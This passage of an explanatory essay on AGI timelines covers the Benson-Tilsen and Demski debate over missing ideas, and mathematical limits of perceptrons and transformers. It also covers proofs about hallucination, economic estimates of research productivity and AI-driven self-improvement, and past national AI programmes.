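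The worked example can take a second input of this kind. Suppose AGI also needs between 1 and 1,000 units of original thinking about intelligence, again spread evenly over the orders of magnitude, and that the amount available starts at 1 unit and grows by 10% a year. That covers 1.4% of its range each year. If the two requirements are independent, the chance of success within t years is

P(t) = C(t) × I(t)

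where C is the share of the computing range covered by then, and I the share of the ideas range. After ten years of fivefold growth in computing power, C is 58% but I is only 14%, so P is 8%. From year 18 onwards, computing power is no longer an obstacle. P is still only 28% after 20 years, and it takes 36 years to reach 50%. With computing power as the only requirement, it would take less than nine.

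Faster growth in computing power, the plentiful input, would hardly help. If computing power grew 25-fold every year, it would still take 36 years to reach a 50% chance of success. Raising the growth of original thinking from 10% to 21% a year would cut the wait to 18 years.

This result depends on how sure we are that ideas are missing, a view Benson-Tilsen holds "not super strongly". If there is a 50% chance that existing ideas are enough, the chance of success within ten years is about 33% instead of 8%, and nearly all of that chance comes from the case in which no ideas are missing. Benson-Tilsen's own guess in 2023 was much lower, a 3–10% chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years. He gave a further 40–45% to the following 45 years or so, with even odds by around 2075.

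He also doubts that the top of Shulman's range is high enough. He agrees that a big enough simulated evolution would eventually produce AGI, but he expects a first attempt to produce almost nothing beyond what its designers had built in. A more detailed simulation would help but would use more computing power, and shortcuts to save computing power might remove the part of the search that made evolution work. If he is right, the range extends further than Shulman thinks, and each year of growth covers a smaller share of it.

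### Why a missing obstacle is not a design

Some people expect AGI soon because they no longer see anything in the way. Benson-Tilsen replies that a bridge carries traffic because somebody worked out how to make it bear the load, not merely because nothing prevents it.

He considers cases where things work by default. Animal breeders get results without understanding genetics because their animals carry a huge stock of useful genes. An engineer can assume that a new version of a familiar product will work because experience with earlier versions will fill in the details. He thinks people building AGI have nothing similar to draw on, since nobody has built anything like it.

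In the 2025 debate, Benson-Tilsen argued that human writing mostly records results. Mathematicians publish their proofs and leave out nearly all the false starts and small judgements that led to them, so a model trained on the proofs doesn't learn how to discover them. Demski accepted that a mind's inner workings are hard to recover from its writing, but he thought that rewarding successful attempts could still produce the habits of thought that lead to discoveries. He expected that, to keep improving at proofs, a reasoning model would at some point have to invent new abstractions as it worked.

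A related argument holds that AGI needs just one more ingredient, such as memory, continual learning or self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned through self-play, so it never ran short of training data. A proponent might conclude that the field now has self-play and can get the rest of its benefits by applying it elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen objects that a child's play is much richer than a game against a copy of oneself, and the first working version of an idea is rarely its most general or powerful one.

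These objections don't show that AGI is far off. One of Benson-Tilsen's readers asked why he was so confident that it would take decades, since a clever way of training models continuously might need little new theory. The reader pointed out that training methods had already produced abilities far more complex than their inventors understood, and that this had required less understanding than the reader would have guessed. Benson-Tilsen accepted that nobody knows how much more powerful the learning process has to be. His bridge analogy works against anyone who claims that the design is finished, but it doesn't show how much of the design is missing.

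### Trying until something works

Some of Benson-Tilsen's readers answered that more computing power also produces ideas. One had several projects on hold because they would be practical only if language models were between 100 and a million times faster. Another pointed out that recent advances had given researchers many new parts to experiment with, and that simple experiments can succeed before anyone understands why. On this view, the two inputs in the worked example are not independent, because growth in computing power speeds up the growth of ideas. Benson-Tilsen agreed that more computing power would allow new experiments and that some would work, but he expected the gains to level off.

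A third reader argued that there can't be very many hard obstacles to human intelligence, because evolution overcame all of them despite being a crude designer. The reader added that language models show people can overcome at least some of these obstacles far faster than evolution did. Benson-Tilsen objected to calling evolution brute force, because it searched over a great many kinds of design at once. But he expects people to be about a million times faster than evolution, though that could still take decades.

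A listener at an earlier live debate had compared AI's shortcomings to whack-a-mole, with a new one appearing whenever the last is fixed, and suggested that only a systematic understanding of intelligence could deal with them all. Demski's best reply is that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again, so they don't need to foresee every shortcoming as long as they can keep removing the ones they find.

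He thought the companies had already shown that they could change course. The first GPT models learned to imitate human text, so they were limited to what people could write. Training on human ratings, which came with ChatGPT in November 2022, raised the limit to what people could recognise as good. Reasoning models, from September 2024, raised it again by rewarding answers that a program could check. That makes performance beyond the human level possible wherever such checks exist, but much of what Benson-Tilsen means by original thinking is slow work that no program can grade.

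Demski also changed his mind about sample efficiency. He had thought that language models needed so much data because their architecture couldn't represent human concepts. Then he read about the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person encounters. With changes to the architecture and repeated passes over the same data, some models matched GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 was far weaker than the models of 2025. Demski replied that the teams had small budgets and that a larger effort might match GPT-4. The result is evidence against the view that these networks can't learn language from a human-sized sample, but it is little evidence that they would learn everything else as efficiently.

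His other hope was that AI would speed up AI research without being very creative itself. A professor might have a plan for an AI system that takes several generations of students 30 years to build. If AI could write the code in a few weeks, researchers could try all the neglected ideas in the literature and learn quickly from the failures. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would help, but doubted that it would do much more than double the pace of the research that matters. He thought that most people never have the kind of idea needed, so ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many of these ideas. He later made a related point in reply to a reader, using the example of a program that spends 50% of its running time on one part and 25% on each of two others. Cutting the first part to 1% makes the program about twice as fast, but cutting it further to 0.1% makes almost no difference.

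Patel had pressed Shulman on the same problem in 2023, suggesting that a few exceptional researchers set the pace for a whole company. Shulman saw "a lot of truth" in this. If such bottlenecks are strong, he said, most of the benefit comes only when AI can also do the hardest parts of the job. AI can also do useful work that no company would hire people for, such as writing a training curriculum so large that it would need billions of staff.

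The two men also disagreed about what the recent progress showed. Demski compared it to water rising exponentially behind a dam, already several feet deep. Benson-Tilsen answered that a second dam upstream had just opened fully, meaning that companies had started training on the stock of human text. Because they could do that only once, he argued, the rise was no guide to what would follow. He compared the progress to a carriage drawn by one horse, then two, four and eight, which does not show that horses will one day pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that powerful, but only after engineers invented other kinds of engine. Demski replied that most of the water from the upstream dam had yet to arrive, and that it might be enough to break the next one by helping people combine every good idea already published.

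Demski did not think more computing power would be enough by itself. He put the chance of superintelligence by July 2030 at no more than 10% if the only change were training runs 568 times larger. Spreading the probability evenly over 12 orders of magnitude of computing power would give 23% for the same growth. The rest of his forecast relied on new methods, and he became less confident when he counted them. Major changes in training had come about once every two years, which left time for only one or two more before AI would have to take over much of the work. During the debate, he lowered his estimated chance of an intelligence explosion before 2030, in which AI rapidly improves itself, from about 50% to about 30%.

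Benson-Tilsen still thought that was too high. He agreed that a bridge becomes much more likely once people are trying to build one. But he wanted to see a working demonstration of the core elements before predicting that they would finish within a few years. When Demski asked for concrete predictions, Benson-Tilsen said that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the day with 300 times less training data. He also doubted that they would come up with many new concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. A hard proof built from existing concepts would not by itself disprove that last prediction.

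## What mathematical proofs of limits show

Benson-Tilsen's doubts are judgements about research that a surprising result could change, whereas no amount of research can undo a mathematical proof of a limit. But a proof can remain true and still have little relevance to the systems people build later, as happened with the best-known proof about neural networks.

### Four inequalities

The perceptron, a network from the late 1950s, has a single layer of adjustable weights. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, it answers 1 when

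w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or is the function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. To compute it, a perceptron would have to meet four conditions at once.

| x₁, x₂ | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and the last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no weights will work, however long anyone trains the network.

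A second layer solves the problem. One hidden unit, h₁, outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0, that is, when at least one input is 1. Another, h₂, outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0, that is, when both inputs are 1. The output unit outputs 1 when h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 > 0. This total is 0.5 when exactly one input is 1, so the network outputs 1, and −0.5 when the inputs are equal, so it outputs 0.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a broader version in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They allowed the perceptron a first layer of fixed detectors, each computing any function of the inputs connected to it, and asked whether the network could tell if the number of 1s among n inputs is odd. It can't if every detector misses at least one input. Flipping an input that a detector misses turns an odd case into an even one without changing the detector's value. Each detector's values therefore add up to the same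 total over all the odd cases as over all the even ones, and so do the weighted sums. But if the perceptron were always correct, its weighted sum would be above zero in every odd case and at or below zero in every even one, so the odd total would be larger.

The 1969 theorem still holds, but it applies to only one architecture. Funding for neural networks fell in the years after 1969 and later recovered. Researchers still had to find a way to train networks with hidden layers, because knowing that suitable weights exist is not enough to find them.

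To judge a proof like this, it helps to ask whether it rules out getting every case right or even typical ones, whether the limit also applies to people, and whether a small change of set-up avoids it. A perceptron can get three of the four exclusive-or cases right by computing "or", so the proof only rules out getting all four. People have no trouble with exclusive-or, so the proof shows a weakness of the machine, not of thinking in general. Adding one more layer lets the network compute exclusive-or.

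### One pass through a transformer

Today's language models are transformers, networks in which every position in a text takes in information from earlier positions at each layer. The exclusive-or proof does not apply to them because they have many layers. But the number of layers is fixed regardless of the text's length, which creates another limit.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) considers a transformer that reads n tokens and answers immediately, calculating with numbers whose length in bits grows only as the logarithm of n. It proves that a circuit of threshold gates can do the same calculation with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of n. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least k of its inputs are 1, so it is a perceptron with equal weights. Theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

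Most theorists believe that TC⁰ leaves out many problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly, such as finding the exact solution to a system of linear equations. Nobody has proved this, so the claim that a transformer cannot solve such equations in one pass depends on that belief being correct. The claim also concerns only long inputs and perfect answers. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer might easily solve the same problems when the input is short.

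Suppose someone rearranges five cups n times and a model has to say where each cup ended up. The obvious method updates the positions after every move, which takes n steps in a row, but a fixed number of layers allows only a limited number of steps. If the model writes down the positions after each move, it can start the next step from the last line it wrote. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this helps.

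| Written steps on an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can compute, including the positions of the cups |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |

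The upper limits in the table again assume precision of about log n bits, where n now includes the written steps. The positive results also require a slightly unusual transformer, for example one whose attention divides equally among the positions it selects and ignores the current one. Precision is probably not decisive, since *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a similar gain from written steps at finite precision. More importantly, the positive results show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer may not learn to use the steps well.

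Their one-pass theorem concerns exact answers, so it does not rule out a model that is right nearly all the time. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) address this in *Ceiling of a Task* by studying the best average accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit could reach. For some tasks, that accuracy is no better than guessing. In the hardest task they tested, each move rearranges five objects in one of 60 ways, and the model must name the combined effect of n moves. A random guess is right one time in 60. This hardness result is also conditional, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ excludes the task.

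Small transformers that He and colleagues trained to write out each step solved this task at every length tested. When the researchers erased the steps before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without written steps solved only short sequences, though adding layers let them solve longer ones. Reinforcement learning did not change the effect of erasing the steps. The theorem implies this because it applies to every setting of the weights.

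The researchers also tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Erasing the models' written steps lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. The drop shows that these models relied on what they had written. It does not show that solving the problems in a single pass is impossible, because nobody knows the best accuracy a single pass could achieve on them.

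A person who had to name the final order of the cups at a glance would probably fail too, and would keep track move by move if allowed to. So the one-pass limit seems to apply to any reasoner with a fixed number of steps. Writing down intermediate results, as reasoning models do, avoids it.

Getting around these limits can take many steps, though. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses about n² steps for an input of n tokens, or roughly a million for 1,000 tokens, to find out whether one point on a map of one-way streets can be reached from another. They think running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is likely to be impractical. Every extra step is also another chance to go wrong, so LeCun's objection about multiplying errors applies here too. In their 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would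 have similar limits. If so, the design that makes training on a huge scale affordable also makes long step-by-step work slow.

### Truth defined to contradict the model

Language models produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove that no model can avoid them entirely. They adapt the argument Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models and all the questions, then define the correct answers so that model 0 is wrong on question 0, model 1 is wrong on question 1, and so on.

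| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. The list can include every stage of every model's training, so more data does not prevent this. Xu and colleagues then define a second set of correct answers, in which the answer to question i differs from the answers given by all models up to number i, so model 5 is wrong about question 5 and every question after it.

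This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the researchers chose the right answers to contradict the models, and nothing suggests that the facts people ask about behave this way. No program on the list can compute the right answers, because it would have to disagree with itself. If the list includes every program that runs in polynomial time, computing those answers must take longer than polynomial time. The theorem is therefore more about very hard questions than about simple facts such as the year a book came out.

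The theorem would also apply to a person if some program could reproduce that person's answers, because that program could go on the list. Outside aids such as document retrieval may well be useful, but a model combined with a search engine is still a program, so the theorem applies to it too and gives no reason to expect it to do better. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless concludes from the theorem that such aids are indispensable.

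The result also depends on what counts as an error. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output per question, so "I don't know" is wrong unless it happens to be that output. If declining is allowed, a system can avoid every falsehood by declining every question. Such a system would be useless, but it shows that the proof is about answering every question correctly, which is much harder than never saying anything false.

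Even a model that must answer every question could be wrong on infinitely many that hardly anyone asks. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that such errors can be made too rare to matter, and that this kind of inevitability does not explain the failures users see.

### Rare facts and tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation closer to practice. They asked an open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

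Their proof compares producing true statements with a simpler job, telling true statements from false ones. Take a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and the other half are random falsehoods. Any language model can sit this test. It marks a statement as true if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. If |V| is the number of valid ones, then

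err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is how often the model produces falsehoods, and err_test is how often it misjudges statements in the test. δ is the error in the total probability the model gives to the statements it marks as true. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pre-training.

The bound holds because both kinds of mistake on the test lead to false output. If the model gives a false statement too much probability, it will sometimes produce that statement. If it gives a true statement too little, the missing probability goes to false statements, apart from the two small corrections. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. If a model misjudged 10% of the statements and δ were 1%, at least 18.7% of its output would be false.

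No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model that has never seen a particular birthday cannot work it out from the others. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already derived a lower bound on the hallucination rate for such arbitrary facts, and the new analysis extends it to prompts and to answers of "I don't know". The number of facts that appear only once in the training data gives an estimate of how many never appear. If 20% of the birthdays there appear only once, the pre-trained model should therefore get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

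Unlike the result of Xu and colleagues, this result concerns ordinary questions. It doesn't depend on the transformer or on predicting one word at a time, so it would also apply to a new architecture trained for the same purpose. But it applies only to a model trained to match the distribution of its training text. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats error-free documents. People can't deduce a stranger's birthday either, but they can say that they don't know it.

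After pre-training, developers could also train models to say when they don't know. Kalai and colleagues think developers have too little reason to do this, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns 0, so it scores better on average by guessing, even when p is 1%. Students also guess in exams, but outside school they learn that confident mistakes have consequences.

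Changing the marking changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing earns

p − c × (1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the designers of the main benchmarks to change their scoring in this spirit, rather than add yet another test for hallucination. So the paper contains a proof about pre-trained models and an argument about incentives. Missing knowledge makes some wrong guesses unavoidable if the model has to answer, but it does not have to answer.

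### Wider claims about scale

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that scale cannot remove five weaknesses of language models: hallucination, poor use of long texts, unreliable reasoning, fragile retrieval of documents and poor matching of images with language. They trace these weaknesses to mathematical barriers, but their proofs support only part of the claim.

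One argument takes a list of models and constructs a task on which each of them gets at least one answer wrong. Another proof shows that any model asked whether computer programs will eventually stop must be wrong about infinitely many of them. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would produce a program that is always right, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The proof is sound, but it applies to every computer program, not only to deep learning models, and it assumes that the model must answer yes or no.

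Two of their other theorems have faulty proofs. The first is that a single truth can contradict every model infinitely often. The formula used to select which model to contradict, k mod (k + 1), always equals k, so each model is contradicted only once. Xu and colleagues define a harsher truth that does establish the claim. The second theorem is that to learn m unrelated yes-or-no facts with error at most ε and confidence 1 − δ, a model needs on the order of (m/ε²) × log(m/δ) examples. The proof treats a sufficient number of examples as the number required. With about m × ln(m/δ) random examples, a learner would see every fact at least once with the same confidence and could memorise them.

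For long texts, they prove a result about attention, the mechanism that decides how much each token contributes. If one relevant token has score s and competes with N − 1 irrelevant ones, its share of the attention is roughly

e^s / (e^s + (N − 1) × M)

where M is the average of e^score over the irrelevant tokens. If s stays fixed, the share shrinks towards zero as the text grows. To keep half the attention when M is 1, s must be 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million. A text 1,000 times longer therefore needs a score only twice as high. Mohsin and colleagues say that ordinary training *may* not produce such scores, and they list several remedies, including attention that considers only the most promising tokens. This is hard to square with their conclusion that the loss is a "mathematical necessity".

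Other claimed limits are not proved. The derivation of a tradeoff between creativity and accuracy starts from the assumption that accuracy plus weighted creativity equals a constant, which already implies that one must fall when the other rises. The explanation of poor reasoning, that training to predict text rewards familiar patterns more than valid inference, is a plausible argument backed by experiments, but better training could change the outcome.

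*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes more carefully between worst cases and typical ones. It reports that automated tools correctly determined whether each of 2,057 benchmark programs would stop, and that language models were nearly as accurate. No method can do this for every possible program, but people tend to write programs with regular loops and a conventional structure.

Zhao's own proof concerns learning. The VC dimension of a family of functions is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Zhao shows that it is infinite for the family of all computable functions, because for any finite set of labeled examples, some program stores the labels in a table and answers 0 to everything else. By a standard theorem, no learner that considers the whole family can guarantee low error from finite data for every distribution the data might come from.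 This limit would apply to people too, and it no longer holds if the learner can rule out most functions in advance. Zhao thinks real text, images and programs are structured enough to make learning possible despite the theorem.

He also collects known results, including one that is harder to dismiss as a rare exception. Anyone with the key can easily compute the AES encryption function. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can work it out from examples without the key, even when the key is an ordinary, randomly chosen one. So a function can be easy to compute but practically impossible to learn. Whether human-like intelligence is such a function is a separate dispute.

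In the rest of the paper, Zhao proposes ranking tasks in five levels by the feedback a learner gets, from none to an immediate and certain check of every output. He predicts that scaling works most reliably at the top level, and accepts that a systematic exception would count against this prediction. Code ranks near the top because compilers and tests catch mistakes. He attributes the success of reasoning models partly to such checks.

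Zhao writes that systems built on statistical prediction cannot prove theorems, because proof requires certainty. But he also places formal theorem proving at the top level and expects steady progress there, because a program can verify every proof. Both statements can be right if the first is about the network alone and the second is about a network combined with a proof checker. A network that only predicts text cannot certify its own proof, but the checker can reject every invalid one.

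## How well research effort predicts progress

Most of the failures people complain about have no impossibility proof behind them, so a forecaster has to judge what more research is likely to achieve. Economists have studied that question in other fields, starting from a simple relation:

growth of a technology = research productivity × research effort

Research effort can be measured as the number of researchers, or as spending divided by what a researcher costs. Research productivity is defined as growth per unit of effort, so growth always equals productivity times effort. This can't be used to predict growth until someone measures whether productivity holds steady. Suppose 100 researchers improve a battery by 10% a year, and ten years later it takes 200 to achieve the same yearly improvement. Research productivity has halved, and someone who knew only that effort had doubled might have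 forecast growth of 20%.

Productivity can fall because the easy ideas run out, or because researchers duplicate one another's work. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use an equation from the economist Charles Jones that separates these losses:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of the technology, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder each improvement gets as the technology advances. If β is 1, the same effort produces half as much growth once A has doubled. The exponent λ falls below 1 when researchers duplicate work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises growth by only 41%.

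When effort and technology both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side has to stay constant, which gives

growth of A = r × growth of I, where r = λ/β

If r is 0.5, effort that grows by 20% a year sustains progress of 10% a year. But if effort levels off, even at a very high level, progress keeps slowing. Shulman's argument from rising inputs has the same weakness, because it depends on inputs continuing to rise.

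The equation also lets A rise for ever, whereas a built-in limit would cap it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mention chip-level software that runs at 50% efficiency. Researchers can at most double that, because efficiency can't exceed 100%. An estimate of r describes past progress, so it can't show whether there is a limit ahead.

### Chips, crops and medicines

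*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with its results in industries and products where both can be measured. It measures effort as an effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, and results as the growth of whatever the researchers were trying to improve.

For decades the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each one contributes less than an eighteenth as much. Research on better corn and soybean seeds grew more than 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields rose at roughly the same modest rate as before. Research on new drugs grew about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, but the number of drugs approved each year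 less than doubled. Across the whole US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

Progress continued in each of these fields only because research effort multiplied. Optimists about AI can point out that engineers kept Moore's law going for decades by adding researchers, while pessimists can question whether it would have lasted without them.

The choice of cases slightly favours the optimist. As Erdil and colleagues note, Bloom's team dropped cases where they could not match the research to the result. They dropped the price of light, for example, because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all helped to lower it. Such a study also needs a steady stream of results to measure, so it tends to leave out problems where heavy spending produced no progress.

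Other economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found that US firms' patents per unit of research rose over 45 years, while the firms' growth, after accounting for their patents, declined. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) found that research in US manufacturing became more effective between 1976 and 2018, but that new products made rivals' technology obsolete sooner.

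Patent counts are an unreliable measure, because a change in the law can raise them without any change in research. Neither result changes the figures for chips. But both suggest that in AI, the number of new techniques could rise quickly while the usefulness of the systems rises much more slowly.

### What effort has achieved in AI

The usual measure of progress in AI methods is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power a network needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated it from about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started with a scaling law that predicts a model's loss from its number of weights and the amount of its training text. Then they added the year of publication to capture how much better a newer model performs than an older one of the same size trained on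 the same amount of text.

The computing power needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8 times a year (1.8 to 5.3). Increases in computing power contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did. The estimate covers only pre-training. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and other colleagues instead put the results of many benchmarks on one scale and found somewhat higher rates of algorithmic progress.

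Estimating r also requires knowing how fast research effort grew. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff at leading labs and computing power for experiments each grew about threefold a year, and that algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, which makes r about 1. On that estimate, efficiency has so far grown at about the same proportional rate as research effort.

Estimates of r are very uncertain. Erdil and colleagues estimated it at about 0.8 for computer chess. Their 90% interval for reinforcement learning ran from 0.46 to 3.67, so effort growing by 20% a year could sustain progress of 9% to 73% a year. The range was 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision and 1.28 to 6.90 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems.

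They also report a more basic problem. A useful measure of effort should at least predict progress better than a model in which effort has no effect (λ = 0), but often none of the available measures does so significantly. Effort figures alone are therefore a weak guide to future progress, though this doesn't mean that research is useless.

Research effort is an imperfect predictor of progress, partly because progress can come in jumps. The chess program Stockfish improved gradually for years and then leapt ahead in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. Counting the people working on chess programs would not have predicted the date of that jump. The rate of progress also differs greatly between problems. Ho and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, by Sherry and Thompson (2021), in which many stagnated while others improved enormously.

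Algorithmic efficiency is also only loosely related to the failures that critics care about. A network can reach the same loss with a third of the computing power and still tell someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash. Sample efficiency is closer to Chollet's concern. Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Florian Dorner, which found that the amount of experience the best reinforcement-learning systems needed halved every 5 to 18 months on video games and simulated physical tasks. But these systems trained on the same tasks they were tested on, so the gain doesn't show that they could handle unfamiliar ones.

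### When AI does some of the research

AI systems now contribute to AI research, so progress could add to effort even if nobody hired more people. Cunningham and colleagues calculate when this process would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Let u be the extra research effort a lab gets from a model that scores one point higher. The extra effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about r × u, and the index rises by 6.5 points for each unit of growth in efficiency, measured as a natural logarithm. One point must therefore lead to more than one further point:

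r × u × 6.5 > 1

If r is 1, AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if u, the productivity gain per index point, exceeds 15%. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Claude gained 16 index points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain is a compound increase of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is very likely too high, and conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, although the effect seems to be growing.

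Their conclusion depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress one uses. The table applies their formula to the range of estimates they collected.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r, if effort triples every year | u must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pre-training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pre-training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (pre-training) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
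| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

The threshold falls below 9% at the highest estimate, which would reverse the conclusion. At the lowest estimate, AI assistance would have to be several times more useful than it is.

In a simple simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that friction will prevent this, because more of the work gets repeated as people assign more agents to a problem. In Jones's equation, that is a λ well below 1. Thousands of copies of one model may well duplicate one another's work more than thousands of people would, since the copies all had the same training.

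Researchers disagree about how well research effort predicts progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading labs. The interviewers had invited 182 people and found some participants through personal contacts, so the sample may not represent the field.

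### Why the causes are hard to separate

If leading labs triple both their staff and their computing power each year, total effort triples however the two are weighted. This makes the estimate of r less dependent on the weights, but it also means the record can't show what would happen if one of them stopped growing, which forecasters need to know. Extra researchers might make up for a shortage of chips, or they might have to wait for chips to become available. OpenAI used an estimated 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on work other than final training runs, which suggests that experiments need a lot of it. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out whether researchers can make up for scarce chips by studying how labs responded to changes in the relative cost of the two, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

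Better algorithms and more computing power are also hard to tell apart. Researchers usually assume that capability C equals algorithmic quality A times training compute T, and they work out A by dividing C by T. Cunningham and colleagues show what goes wrong if some algorithms pay off only at large scale. In their extreme example,

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose the quality of an algorithm, A, is 100 and computing power, T, is 3, so that C is 9. If a lab doubles its computing power to 6, C rises to 36. The usual calculation would then estimate that A had risen from 3 to 6, although nobody has improved the algorithm. If computing power stopped growing at 6, even a much better algorithm would leave C at 36. Real algorithms are less extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues regard the evidence for some bias towards large scale as conclusive. Some researchers also attribute most algorithmic progress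 to better training data, and almost nobody outside the labs knows how much the labs spend on that data.

Spending is a poor measure of research effort because it mixes quantities with prices. If a lab's wage bill triples because rivals are bidding for the same people, the lab has no more researchers than before. Chip prices fall quickly while wages do not, and economists have no standard price index for AI research. Erdil and colleagues add that r depends on whose effort is counted. If efficiency triples each year and only a few leading labs count, whose effort also triples, r is 1. If the whole field counts, and its effort grows by 50% a year, r is 2.7.

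Labs could get better evidence from an experiment, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, in which they give teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive. As a cheaper option, they propose that labs ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

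### Four bets on AI

Governments and companies have also made large investments in AI with stated goals. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The US defence research agency DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative a year later, partly in response. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense. Google started its self-driving car project, now Waymo, in 2009, and it soon had many competitors.

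The sums in the table are only roughly comparable because they are not adjusted for inflation. *The New York Times* reported the cost of the Japanese project when it ended in 1992, and Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002) covers the American one. Yuxi Liu estimated the figure for Cyc in the essay *Cyc* (2025). *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported the total for self-driving cars in 2022.

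| Programme | Money spent | Stated goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | More than $400 million | Parallel computers that reason by logic, converse and translate | Working parallel computers with few users, and no machine that could converse freely |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | Machine intelligence, shown in a driverless vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a battle-management system | Prototypes and advances in computing, but no general machine intelligence |
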